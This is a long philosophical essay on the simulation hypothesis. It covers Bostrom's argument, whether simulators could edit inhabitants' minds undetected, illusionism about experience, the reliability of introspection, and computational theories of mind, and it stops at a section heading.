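# Simulated experience and edited minds: whether a mind inside a simulation could be fully deceived

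## Simulated worlds, simulated minds and the power to edit them

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that human beings live inside a computer simulation, meaning that their surroundings, and possibly their own brains, are states of a machine that somebody else is running. Philosophers have long told stories about wholesale deception, from Descartes' demon onwards, but since the early 2000s they have also debated whether this one might be true. An obvious objection is that somebody would have noticed a flaw by now. A common reply is that the simulators, who run the simulation and can read or change its states, would correct anyone who noticed.

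This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that a mind inside a computer can have experiences, meaning states there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. The second is that someone with enough access to a mind can rewrite its memories, beliefs and reasoning at will. Both can be disputed, and the second can also be partly tested through experiments on people, animals and artificial neural networks.

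### Brains in computed worlds, and minds made of computation

The word "simulation" covers two quite different situations. In the older story, a computer supplies the surroundings of an ordinary biological brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2003) gives the standard picture in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. A brain floats in a vat, and its internal state is just like that of a brain in a skull. A giant computer model of a world determines the signals that reach its nerves, and the commands it sends out move a simulated body in the model. Neo, the hero of the 1999 film *The Matrix*, is in nearly this position, except that his brain is still in a body and machines run the computer.

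In the other predicament, the inhabitant is also a computation, a running model of a brain or of a psychology, with no biological brain anywhere. It perceives the simulated world because it is part of the same program. In his book *Reality+* (2022), extracted in Nautilus as *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, Chalmers calls inhabitants with biological brains "biosims" and fully simulated ones "pure sims". Both kinds can share a world. Neo is a biosim, while Agent Smith, the program that hunts him, is a pure sim.

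Changing one of Neo's memories would require a sort of neurosurgery, while changing one of Agent Smith's would only require altering values in a machine. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, remarks that code may be easier to manipulate than brains. This is not certain, because someone who could overwrite any value in the machine might still not know which values make up a particular memory.

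Whether a pure sim has experiences depends on substrate independence, the thesis that the right organisation is enough for experience, whether the material is carbon-based neurons, silicon processors or something else. Nick Bostrom, in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), assumes a modest version, on which a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. Chemicals smaller than a synapse still matter on this version, but only through their effect on the computation. Bostrom does not need the thesis to be a necessary truth, or a program that merely talks like a person to be conscious. He calls the modest thesis widely accepted, but others dispute it, including the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), who doubts that experience like ours could exist in non-biological form.

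### Bostrom's argument, and the director who edits

Bostrom asks what would follow if some civilisations reached a "posthuman" stage, with the computing power that known physics appears to allow. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of its own history detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Let p be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach this stage, i the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

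F = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1).

Because N would be enormous, F is close to one unless p or i is close to zero. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then p × i × N is 100, and F is about 99 percent. So at least one of three things must be true. Almost all civilisations die out before the posthuman stage, or almost none of the survivors runs ancestor-simulations in any number, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to argue that, if the third is true, we are almost certainly in a simulation. The principle is that a person who knows that a fraction x of such observers are in simulations, and has no information about which group they belong to, should believe to degree x that they are in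 one.

The argument's conclusion is thus not that we live in a simulation, and in 2003 Bostrom suggested spreading belief roughly evenly over the three possibilities. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out that the formula fails if civilisations that never simulate anything have vastly larger populations than those that do, since most people could then be living outside simulations even with p and i well above zero. One of their two remedies is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor; in their worked example, a factor of up to a million causes no problem. Critics have instead challenged the argument's presuppositions, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that there is no good reason to believe what it purports to show.

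Bostrom concedes that simulating a whole universe down to the quantum level is out of reach, but argues that the simulators need only compute enough that the inhabitants notice no irregularities. They can leave out the inside of the Earth and store distant stars in compressed form. They can also track what every inhabitant believes, and so fill in microscopic detail just before somebody looks through a microscope. These shortcuts will sometimes cause errors. When they do, the director of the simulation could "edit the states of any brains that have become aware of an anomaly", or "skip back a few seconds and rerun the simulation" so that the problem never arises.

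Editing a mind and rerunning the simulation are different operations. An edit leaves the past as it was and tampers with the mind, which means changing someone's memories, beliefs or reasoning directly rather than by giving them evidence. A rerun discards the seconds in which the person noticed the anomaly. The mind that continues from the restored state never saw it, and nobody has written anything false into that mind. If editing were impossible, Bostrom's simulators could still rerun the simulation or, failing that, simulate the world more carefully. His argument about numbers therefore does not depend on the director, but the stronger and more popular claim that nobody inside could ever find out, because anyone who did would promptly forget, does.

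Bostrom has come closer to that thought over the years. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) repeats both remedies, "retrospective brain editing" and returning to a "save point", and now holds that simulators could "easily" keep us from finding out. He argues that simulators would have digital access to all the internal mental states of the people they simulate, and that ordinary brains, without any technological help, already fail most nights to notice that they are dreaming, however absurd the dream. Dreams are good evidence that a mind can overlook gross anomalies, but the comparison is limited because a dreamer's critical faculties are generally weak and nobody chooses what the dreamer believes instead. The director has to remove one observation from an alert physicist without impairing the rest of her mind.

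### Input, memory, reasoning, experience

A simulator could try to control a mind at several points, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

The vat scientist controls the subject's sensory input. The subject keeps her own memories and ability to reason, so she can test her world, and a poorly built one will fail. Nautilus' extract from Chalmers uses the 1999 film *The Thirteenth Floor* as an example. In the film, the simulators have built only Southern California. When the protagonist drives toward Nevada, he passes road-closed signs, keeps going, and sees the mountains turn into thin green lines.

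A simulator might have to handle several kinds of memory separately. Episodic memory is memory of an event one lived through, such as yesterday's dinner. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which most people know without remembering how they learned it. Working memory holds a few items in mind for the seconds they are in use, like the carried digit in a sum. Noticing and remembering an anomaly uses all three, because the driver needs to know how mountains normally look, hold that in mind while comparing it with what he sees, and afterwards remember having seen it. A director who steps in within seconds has a fresh memory trace to deal with, but after a week the director has to deal with everything the driver has thought, said and done about the anomaly.

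Unlike erasing a memory, implanting one also requires a source for its details. Chalmers imagines simulators who have built only New York, and a New Yorker who comes home remembering a trip to San Francisco that never took place. The obvious source for her detailed memories is a detailed model of San Francisco, which the simulators were trying to avoid building.

A simulator could interfere with reasoning, the process by which a person draws conclusions from what she sees and remembers. Descartes' demon does this when it makes someone doubt that two plus three is five. A simulator could leave the green lines in plain view and the driver's memory of them intact, but make him conclude that he needs new glasses. Chalmers calls such interventions, along with the manipulation of perception, memory and action, "mind control". He treats doubts about mind control separately from doubts about simulation,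 because a demon or a surgeon could do the same to someone in an unsimulated world.

Experience is the hardest of the four to place. Controlling it would mean controlling what a pain or a colour is like for the subject, rather than what she believes or remembers about it. Bostrom touches on this difference when he considers simulators who skip parts of people's lives and fill in false memories of them. If they skipped all the painful parts, he writes, there would be no suffering in the world, only the illusion of having suffered. He calls the idea far-fetched and adds that one can entertain it seriously only when one is not suffering. A memory of toothache might well be false, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a present toothache to be false.

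### Where the familiar cases fall

*Innocence Lost* (Dainton, 2002) gives the fullest early classification of such cases. A simulation is complete if artificial means generate every aspect of the subject's experience, and partial if they generate only some. It is "hard" if it works by tampering with a brain and "soft" if it consists of running software. An active subject makes her own choices in a virtual world, while a passive one lives through a programmed course of experiences, including the impression of choosing. She may keep her original psychology or have it replaced with artificial memories, beliefs, desires and traits. She may share the world with other minds or be alone among characters without minds of their own. The last four distinctions give sixteen combinations, but Dainton discards the four in which passive subjects share a world, because they cannot affect one another and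 so cannot form a community.

On this scheme, a simulation is partial if a person keeps her own mind in a wholly virtual environment, as in *The Matrix*. It is also partial in the reverse case, where she wakes and sees her own bedroom but has Napoleon's memories and character. Alex Proyas's film *Dark City* (1998), which Dainton does not discuss, is close to the Napoleon case. Its inhabitants live in a physical city, but every midnight their captors put them to sleep, rearrange the streets and inject them with new memories, so a poor couple may wake up rich and remember always having been rich. The plot follows from the hero waking before his injection is complete.

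| Case | What the mind runs on | Surroundings | Psychology | Course of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo in *The Matrix* | brain | computed | original | active |
| Agent Smith | program | computed | original | active |
| Dainton's Napoleon case | brain | physical | replacement | active |
| *Dark City* | brain | physical | replacement | active |
| Nozick's experience machine, which feeds a person a pleasant life | brain | computed | suppressed | passive |
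| Person in an ancestor-simulation | program | computed | original | active |

Bostrom's director does not fit neatly into any of these rows. The person he edits has lived her whole life in the simulation, and Dainton counts the psychology of every such person as original, yet the director has just changed part of hers. Replacement in Dainton's sense swaps one whole character for another, whereas the director wants to make a small change and leave her character alone. That is arguably harder, because the change has to be consistent with the rest of her psychology.

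In a passive simulation, the simulators write the whole script, including the subject's doubts and conclusions, so they control everything the subject appears to think. But the subject has only what Dainton calls an apparent psychology, and it is questionable whether it holds any beliefs for the simulators to falsify. A script is also of little use to simulators who want to learn how people would behave. The more interesting case is an active mind, which reasons for itself but can be edited by someone else.

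### Full deception and five tests of an edit

Full deception is the condition in which simulators can make a mind believe, remember and conclude whatever they choose, without its finding out. Bostrom's director can keep a simulation going with less power than this, because he only has to remove unwelcome observations as they occur and can replace them with any harmless belief. Full deception requires that simulators can install any content they like, even if it conflicts with the rest of what the person thinks. Someone could therefore doubt that full deception is possible and still expect the director to keep the simulation going.

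Five tests show how far a given edit goes towards either. Suppose an astronomer notices one night that a patch of stars has failed to appear. She phones a colleague and records the observation in her log. The simulators want her to remember an ordinary clear sky.

The first test is specificity, which requires the edit to write the intended content and nothing else. It fails if she loses the whole evening or can no longer recognise Orion. Integration requires connected beliefs to change to match. She rang her colleague in some excitement, so she now needs another reason for having rung, and the simulators must also deal with the log and the colleague, since both are outside her head. Concealment requires that she not notice the change, either while it happens or on looking back. Persistence requires the edit to last. If she remembers the missing stars a month later, the edit has worked for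 only a month. Reliability requires the method to work in most subjects. Even that may not be enough for the director, because if a thousand people were watching the same patch of sky, a method that works on 99 in 100 of them leaves about ten who remember and can compare notes.

An edit can do well on one test and badly on another. Poor integration leaves something for the subject to find, so it tends to lead to a failure of concealment, but only if she looks. An edit may also stay hidden only because she had no reason to check, so an experiment whose subjects had no such reason is weak evidence that they could not have found out.

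## Whether an experience can be merely simulated

A toothache seems to hurt no matter what or who causes it. Yet people who discuss simulated worlds talk about "simulated experiences" or "subjectively real" simulations, as if an inhabitant's pain might be no more real than the simulated rain.

### Three meanings of the phrase

"Simulated experience" can mean a real experience of unreal things. When Neo falls from a simulated building in *The Matrix*, he feels ordinary terror even though there is no concrete below him. Similarly, a child who wakes screaming from a nightmare about a wolf was really frightened, even though there was no wolf.

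"Simulated experience" can also mean a description of an experience that nobody has. A novelist can describe a character's migraine. A programmer can write a training program for medical students in which a virtual patient's pain rises from four to seven when a student presses on his abdomen. Nobody feels the migraine or the abdominal pain, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. Some of the people in Bostrom's simulations might be like the virtual patient. He considers the possibility that simulators save computing power by fully simulating only a few people and making the rest shadow people, who have no experiences.

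The remaining possibility is that someone feels an experience that is unreal. Her tooth hurts, yet there is no pain, only a simulation of it. Unlike the other two possibilities, this one looks like a contradiction. If the inhabitant of a simulation has a toothache at all, it hurts, even if her dentist and her brain are both computed. The computed dentist affects only what her experience is about, and the computed brain affects only what it consists of. It is easy to miss this and reason that, because both are computed, her toothache must be as unreal as the dentist.

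### The argument from appearance

The apparent contradiction can be set out as a short argument.

1. An experience that is merely simulated seems, to the person who has it, to be something that it is not.
2. With experience, seeming is being. If it seems to someone that she is in pain, she is in pain.
3. Therefore nothing that anyone feels is a merely simulated experience.

The opening premise generalises from ordinary fakes, such as a wooden decoy that seems to be a duck. It has to refer to the person having the experience, because an actor's groans can seem like pain to an audience even though he feels nothing. Someone who uses "simulated" to mean only "produced by a computer" will reject the premise, but she can still accept the conclusion, because she can say that simulated pains are real pains, much as synthetic diamonds are real diamonds.

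The argument from appearance depends mostly on its second premise. The best-known defence of that premise comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who contrasts pain with heat in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Heat is the motion of molecules. A person can have the sensation of heat when nothing near her is hot, and molecules can move fast where nobody feels anything, so heat and the sensation of heat can each occur without the other. In contrast, anyone who has the sensation of pain is in pain, and anyone who lacks the sensation is not. Kripke used this contrast to argue that pain cannot be identical with a brain state. That conclusion is much more controversial, but the argument from appearance requires only the contrast. A simulator can make a cold stove feel hot by supplying the sensation without the heat, while there seems to be no way to supply the sensation of pain without the pain.

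John Searle writes that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality", a remark that Frankish (2016) quotes in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* in order to dispute it. Searle has also long denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. These views are consistent, because the first implies only that whatever a simulated person feels is real. It gives no reason to think that she feels anything. A program that prints "it seems to me that I am in pain" might have no experience at all.

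### Two objections to Bostrom

Bruiger (2023), in *A Refutation of the Simulation Argument*, raises two objections that look quite different once the three meanings are separated. One is that there can be no fake without a genuine version. He writes that people who doubt their world either remember no other world or suspect that their memory of one is faked. He asks what "fake" could mean if there were nothing genuine to compare it with.

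Counterfeit money presupposes real money, but the real money only has to exist somewhere. Someone could still handle nothing but counterfeit notes all her life. So if the worry is about real experiences of unreal things, the objection shows at most that an unsimulated world must exist somewhere. Bostrom can agree, since he allows simulations within simulations but supposes that they all run on a basement level. The objection is stronger against the idea that an experience could be felt and yet unreal. Anyone who calls the felt pain of a simulation's inhabitant fake should be able to say what genuine pain has that hers lacks, and it is hard to think of anything. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on fake pain, since he counts simulated people as observers precisely because they have experiences like ours.

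Bruiger also objects that the question "are you living in a simulation?" presupposes that the observer is real. He argues that someone who doubts her world must also doubt herself, and he asks what it could mean for "a fictional subject to embrace a fictional world as real".

This is a good objection if simulated experience is only a description of an experience that nobody has. The virtual patient is not deceived about his hospital, because there is nobody to deceive. But the simulation argument also fails on that reading. If every simulated person were like the virtual patient, there would be no simulated observers, and the fraction F would be zero however many simulations were running. Bostrom avoids this by explicitly assuming substrate independence.

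Bruiger's real objection is to that assumption. He doubts that consciousness can exist without a body, or that a mind could develop inside a computer without the relation to its surroundings that natural selection gives an organism. These serious doubts concern whether a simulation would have an inhabitant. They don't show that the question is confused if it has one. He also says that a simulated subject has nothing at stake because she has no body, but she would have nothing at stake only if she could not suffer. And he describes simulated people as passive victims rather than agents, citing Bostrom's director, who can edit their brains. But a person still makes her own decisions today even if a surgeon could alter her brain tomorrow. Bruiger concedes at the end that he has not strictly proven or disproven anything.

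### Illusionism

The second premise has more determined opponents. Illusionists hold that experience, as philosophers usually conceive it, does not exist, and only seems to because introspection misrepresents our own minds. The philosopher Galen Strawson has called this the silliest claim ever made. Frankish, who gave illusionism its name, compares consciousness to a case in which someone appears to move objects by thought alone. Scientists could revise physics to make room for psychic forces, explain the feat by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. He thinks they should take the third approach to consciousness.

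In Frankish's account of the supposed trick, seeing a ripe tomato puts the brain into a complicated physical state that affects attention, memory, mood and action. Introspection detects this state but misses nearly all of its detail, and represents it as one simple quality, the felt redness. Frankish calls the physical property that triggers this representation "quasi-phenomenal", and he holds that nothing about it is felt. He borrows an analogy from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a solid Penrose triangle, a figure that cannot exist in three dimensions. Introspection would be like a viewer who can only stand at that angle.

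Many philosophers accept a weaker version, on which the felt redness is real and physical but not really private, indescribable or known with certainty. Frankish considers this view unstable and asks what the feel could be without those three properties.

Frankish argues that the argument from appearance fails because "seeming" is ambiguous. If seeming to be in pain means having an inner experience that feels like pain, the second premise is trivially true, but an illusionist will deny that anyone ever seems to be in pain in that sense. If it means representing oneself as being in pain, people often do seem to be in pain, but the representation can be wrong, so the premise is no longer trivial. Frankish accepts only that the subject herself could not tell an accurate representation of a feel from an inaccurate one.

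This shows that one can deny the premise without contradicting oneself, but it doesn't give a reason to deny it. The main reason concerns where our beliefs about experience come from. Even many people who think that felt qualities are non-physical accept that physical causes fully explain why people talk about them. If that is right, people would insist that they had felt qualities whether or not they did, so their insistence is poor evidence that they do. A realist who thinks the feel of a pain is a physical state can reply that the feel is one of those physical causes. Frankish answers this realist with a second argument, that a feel can affect what a person thinks only if her mind represents it, and that she has no independent way to check the representation.

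Illusionism would not make simulated pains any less real than other pains, so it gives no reason to dismiss the suffering of simulated people that would not apply to everyone else's. If it is true, neither a hospital patient nor an inhabitant of a simulation has the felt quality of pain. Both might have the complicated state, the introspective representation of it, and the distress and avoidance that follow. Frankish thinks that causes and functions determine the content of these representations, so a simulated mind that really had the same functional organisation as a human one would be under the same illusion and as badly off.

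### Realist replies

The natural reply to illusionism is that an illusion is already an experience. *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?* (Karak, 2024) objects that the illusions also seem some way to us, so illusionists have the same thing to explain again. Frankish answers that the inner representations are not felt either, and that they work by producing judgments, reactions and reports. This is consistent, but illusionists must still explain why such machinery produces so vivid a conviction, and Frankish does not claim to have done so. *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish, 2016), his reply to a set of commentaries, describes distrust of the realist intuition as the rational policy while neuroscience is at its present stage, which is a more modest claim than that the intuition is false.

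Chalmers tries to defend the second premise by denying that people know their pains through representations. He holds that they are directly acquainted with their pains, so that having a pain already involves knowing it. But as Frankish points out, a person has to represent her pain in order to think about it, remember it or tell a doctor. Any certainty that acquaintance gives her does not carry over to her thoughts about the pain. A simulator who controlled her representations could therefore determine what she concluded about her pain without changing her acquaintance with it.

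Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that physicalism leads to illusionism but rejects physicalism, partly because the two together would leave our judgments about consciousness without any rational basis. He also thinks they would undermine the evidence from which people built a physical picture of the world. This second objection seems too strong, because a physicist who reads a dial needs eyes and a memory that track the dial, and an illusionist can accept that she has both without accepting that she has any felt qualities. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, instead doubts that people are generally under the illusion that illusionists describe. He notes that terms like "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are technical terms that philosophers define by means of one another.

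### The inversion chamber

In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) makes the stronger claim that realism is incoherent. He separates an experience from the subject's awareness of it and asks whether the awareness could be mistaken. He first supposes that it could, and imagines a chamber that manipulates its occupant's brain for ten minutes. On one setting, she is in agony the whole time but is aware of it as intense pleasure, and afterwards she remembers and reports pleasure. On the other, she is in a state of pleasure but is aware of it as agony.

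Shabasson bets that anybody would choose the ten minutes of agony presented as pleasure. If so, what the experience is like depends entirely on the awareness, and the underlying agony makes no difference to it. The account should then leave the agony out, but without it the awareness has nothing to be awareness of.

If awareness is instead never mistaken, as the second premise implies, he argues that one can only define an experience circularly, as a state with certain features that its subject knows to be an experience. This is like defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows to be a cow, an example he takes from the philosopher J. A. Burgess. To find out whether an animal called Wendy is a cow, one would have to find out whether Charles knows that she is, which would first require finding out whether she is a cow.

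He also considers experience without any awareness, and his example is persuasive. In it, a patient can choose between an anaesthetic that prevents pain and one that permits pain but blocks all awareness of it. She would have no reason to care which she received.

The other steps are weaker. He counts awareness as fallible if it could be wrong in even one possible case, but the chamber requires it to be completely wrong for ten minutes. A realist can accept brief or slight errors and still deny that agony could pass for pleasure for that long. The circle is a problem only for someone who has to define experience by listing everything essential to it, and there are other ways to define a word. In a commentary on Frankish announced as *New Essay in Draft* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines experience by example. Sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams are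 positive cases, the release of growth hormone is a negative one, and experience is the obvious thing that the positive cases share. He does not require it to be private, inexplicable or infallibly known.

An illusionist could accept the same list and say that its members share only quasi-phenomenal properties. Frankish allows that realists and illusionists agree that consciousness exists, if "consciousness" is used in a sense that is neutral about its nature. This agreement is nearly enough for the question about simulation, because a toothache felt by an inhabitant of a simulation belongs on the list if anyone's does.

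### Coffee tasters and revised memories

The chamber affects a present experience, but the illusionist Daniel Dennett also asks what a person can know about how her experience has changed. *Quining Qualia* (1988) describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who loved their employer's coffee when they joined the company but no longer enjoy it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him, but he has become more demanding. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed but the coffee now tastes different to him, so something must have happened to his taste buds or to the way his brain processes taste.

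The two accounts seem opposed, but either man could be wrong. The taste might have shifted too slowly for Chase to notice, and Sanborn might be misremembering what it used to be like. Another sip can't settle the matter, because it gives each man only today's taste. Testing how well they tell coffees apart might help, but Dennett argues that such tests could not decide every case. He also concludes that there may be no taste quality separate from the taster's reactions to it. Realists can reply that there might be a fact about how the coffee used to taste even if Chase has lost access to it. It is harder to deny that a simulator could produce Chase's complaint by altering the taste, his standards or his memory of the old taste, and that he could not tell which from his present experience.

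In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett applies the same thinking to events within a fraction of a second. A long-haired woman without glasses runs past an observer, who a moment later remembers her with glasses because an older memory of a different woman has interfered. On an "Orwellian" account, he consciously saw her without glasses and his brain then falsified the memory, like the officials who rewrite old newspapers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On a "Stalinesque" account, his brain added the glasses before he was conscious of her, as Stalin's prosecutors prepared false evidence before a show trial, so he correctly remembers a false experience. He would give the same reports in either case. Dennett argues that over such short intervals both accounts also fit everything a neuroscientist could measure, and that there is no further fact about which is right.

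Simulators could work in either way. In the case of the astronomer and the missing patch of stars, an Orwellian director lets her see the gap and then changes her memory, while a Stalinesque one fills the gap after the signal has left her eyes but before she is aware of it. Bostrom's retrospective editing is Orwellian, and a rerun from a saved state is neither. Simulators could keep a complete log of a computed brain's states, which no neuroscientist can do for a biological brain. If Dennett is right, even that log would not show whether an edit made fifty milliseconds after the signal arrived had changed an experience or the memory of one. This difficulty disappears at longer intervals, because once she has telephoned a colleague about the gap, she has certainly seen it, and only an Orwellian edit is possible.

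The preprint *If Simulation Hypothesis is Possible, Illusionism is False* describes a more elaborate Stalinesque deception. Grace, an illusionist, lives in a simulated world, but her experiences occur in a brain in a vat outside it. The vat brain receives everything her simulated brain receives but sends nothing back. Its owners add parts that make the colours she experiences more intense. Grace can never report the change, because her reports come from the simulated brain.

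The preprint's conclusion that illusionism is false does not follow. The vat brain has, by stipulation, the same introspective machinery as any other brain, so an illusionist can explain Grace's experiences in the usual way and is mistaken only about where they occur. The story also depends on the idea that an experience could vary while everything the person said stayed the same.

### How well people know their own experience

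The second premise is open to doubt even if experiences are real. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that most people make gross errors about what their current experience is like, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. His clearest example is vision. The eye picks out fine detail only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, yet people usually say that they see a wide area, perhaps a square foot of desk, sharply and all at once. Someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings in a playing card from the side cannot tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost in front of her.

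The card alone shows only that her eyesight is worse than she thought. Her experience might still be sharp all over, if her brain filled in the detail. Schwitzgebel therefore relies more on what happens when people practise attending to parts of the scene they are not looking at. Most people he has talked to conclude that the clear area is tiny and moves around, and that they were wrong before. He suggests that they had been checking each object by looking straight at it, and so had found it clear every time. This evidence is informal and comes from conversations he led, as he half admits when he hopes he has not browbeaten anyone. But if he talked them into a mistake, they are wrong about their experience now rather than before, which supports his argument equally well.

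He gives a similar argument about thinking. At a 2002 seminar in Santa Cruz, professional philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thought has a distinctive feel beyond that of images, inner speech and emotions. At the end, seventeen said it did and eight disagreed. Unless people's inner lives differ enormously, some of these experts were wrong about their own ongoing experience.

Strong pain is the hardest case for him, and he grants that it is difficult to go badly wrong about it. A well-known story from the philosopher Rogers Albritton describes a brief mistake of this kind. Students initiating a newcomer into a fraternity show him a razor, blindfold him and tell him that they will draw it across his throat. He feels something and cries out, believing for a moment that he is in pain. The students have in fact touched him with an icicle, and he then realises that the sensation is one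 of cold.

One could say that the student's belief made him feel pain, but presumably he believed it slightly before he felt it. Or one could say that his judgment did not come from introspection, since it depended on what the others had told him. In *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, the philosopher Nico Silins replies that the student might also judge, by introspection, that he had reached his belief by introspection. He would then still have made an introspective mistake, about how he knows his mind. Albritton's story is an imagined case, so it shows how such an error could happen, but not that it does. Silins thinks the wider sceptical arguments, including Schwitzgebel's, fail.

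Simulators could cause a false judgment about experience more directly than an icicle does. Schwitzgebel imagines neurosurgeons from Alpha Centauri who make someone judge that she is having an experience of red while they suppress the experience itself, and he sees no reason to think this impossible. People who do find it impossible may be confusing two uses of "appears". "It appears that the Democrats will lose" expresses an opinion. "The upper line appears longer", said by someone who knows that the lines are equal, describes how an illusion looks to her. Someone who says that it appears to her that her experience is red is expressing an opinion about her experience, and that opinion could be wrong.

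The distinction limits what the argument from appearance can show. The second premise holds if "seems" describes how something feels, and then there are no felt but unreal toothaches, but it fails if "seems" describes what the person judges. A toothache that a simulator gives an inhabitant is real, but he might be able to make her mistake it for an itch, or believe an hour later that it was milder than it was.

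### What no simulator could make false

Descartes looked for a belief that a deceiver of unlimited power could not make false. In the Second Meditation (1641), having already doubted his body, the physical world and even arithmetic, he observes that no demon can make him nothing while he thinks he is something. This argument is known as the cogito, from the Latin for "I think". The present-tense claim "I am thinking" is true whenever someone thinks it, because thinking it is an instance of thinking, and "I exist" must then be true as well.

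Schwitzgebel points out that this kind of infallibility is easy to achieve. If a person signals "I am holding two flags" in semaphore, the message must be true, because she needs two flags to send it. The thought "I am thinking" must likewise be true, because having it requires thinking. Its truth does not depend on any skill at observing one's own mind. It would be equally true if it resulted from bad reasoning, indigestion or, in one of his examples, evil neurosurgery.

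Descartes claimed more than this. He says that even if he is asleep and there is no light or fire, he certainly seems to see light and feel warmth, and this cannot be false. But thinking "I seem to feel warmth" does not make it true in the way that thinking "I am thinking" does, because a person can think the words without feeling warm. Its certainty depends on the second premise of the argument from appearance. "I am in pain", "I am not angry" and "I see the whole page clearly" are no better protected from error. Schwitzgebel does not commit to saying that even "I am conscious" is safe from error, because he wonders whether someone could judge this without being conscious. An illusionist would say that "I am conscious" is false if it means that one's experiences have felt qualities.

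The protected claim also covers only the present moment. A mind that began a second ago with forty years of false memories could think "I am thinking" and be right, though it would be wrong about nearly everything else it believed about itself. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg objected that Descartes could conclude only that "there is thinking", as one says "there is lightning", and not that an "I" does the thinking.

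The cogito does not prevent tampering either. A simulator cannot make "I exist" false while somebody is thinking it, but he might stop her from thinking it, or make her falsely believe that she does not exist. He could also write "I am thinking" directly into her mind. The thought would be true there, so its truth cannot show her that her thoughts are her own. But "I am thinking" is guaranteed to be true only when it occurs in a mind. If nothing in a computer thinks, the sentence is false when it appears on the screen, and someone reading it cannot tell from the words whether anything in the computer is thinking.

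## Whether running a simulation of a brain produces experience

In 1980 Searle argued against the idea that a computer could have a mind simply by running the right program. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet and a simulated fire doesn't burn anything, so he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to understand or feel anything.

The usual reply to the storm example is that simulating some things produces the real thing. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator, and the simulated calculator adds 7 and 5, the computer really has added 7 and 5. A simulated chess player can beat a human at real chess. So the fact that a simulated storm makes nothing wet doesn't by itself settle whether a simulated brain has experience. Experience might be like wetness, which a simulation only represents, or like calculation, which a simulation also performs.

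Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that even wetness is less simple than it looks, because simulated water can dissolve virtual salt and make a virtual body float. It acts like water inside the simulated world, though not in the computer room. This is little help in deciding whether simulated pain is felt, because the virtual patient also has pain "inside" the training program and nobody feels it.

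### Who decides what a machine computes

Searle later attacked the comparison with calculation too. A calculator contains only voltages and lights, and the lights mean twelve only to people who read them that way. He concluded that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it, and suggested that under the right interpretation even his wall was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. Experience does not depend on an observer's interpretation, since a toothache hurts even if nobody interprets it. If both claims are right, experience cannot be a kind of computation.

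The philosopher Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs it in order to answer it. To illustrate the argument, suppose a machine switches between two states, A and B, every minute. In the seven minutes from 12:00 it goes through ABABABA. If we label a wall clock "A" when its minute hand is at 0, 2, 4 or 6 minutes, and "B" when it is at 1, 3 or 5, the clock also goes through ABABABA. With other labels, the same clock goes through the states of a machine that cycles through C, D and E.

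| Minute hand at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the two-state machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Label for the three-state machine | C | D | E | C | D | E | C |

This works because the hand never returns to an earlier position during the seven minutes, so each position can take whatever label the machine requires. Putnam argued that every ordinary object is like the clock. Radiation and gravity from changing sources constantly act on a rock, so its complete physical state never repeats. Someone could therefore label its successive states with the steps of any finite machine that runs without input. If running the right program is enough for a mind, and a rock runs every such program, then a rock has a mind. Putnam took this as a reason to reject computational theories of mind.

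### Moravec's rock

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argues that a simulated person's inner life depends only on relations within the simulation. The computer's speed makes no difference to her, nor does whether it stores numbers in binary or in Roman numerals. Moravec sees no limit to how indirect the coding can be, so he concludes that if an object contains a mind under any interpretation, that mind is subjectively real. He therefore accepts a claim Putnam found absurd, that under the right interpretation the jostling atoms of a rock are a thinking, self-aware person.

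On this view, a simulation always contains someone to deceive, but deceiving her achieves nothing. Under one codebook, the rock contains the astronomer who saw a patch of stars missing. Under another, it contains the astronomer after the simulators erased her memory of the gap, and under a third, the astronomer who caught them erasing it. The simulators could not bring anyone into existence by switching on their machine, or reduce the number of people who know the truth by editing someone's mind. Bostrom's fraction of people who live in simulations would also lose its meaning, because nobody could count simulated people if every pebble contained all of them. Nor would the view explain why anyone's experience stays orderly from one second to the next, when it becomes noise under so many codebooks.

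Most people who want to keep a computational theory of mind therefore look for a rule about which mappings count.

### Inputs that did not occur

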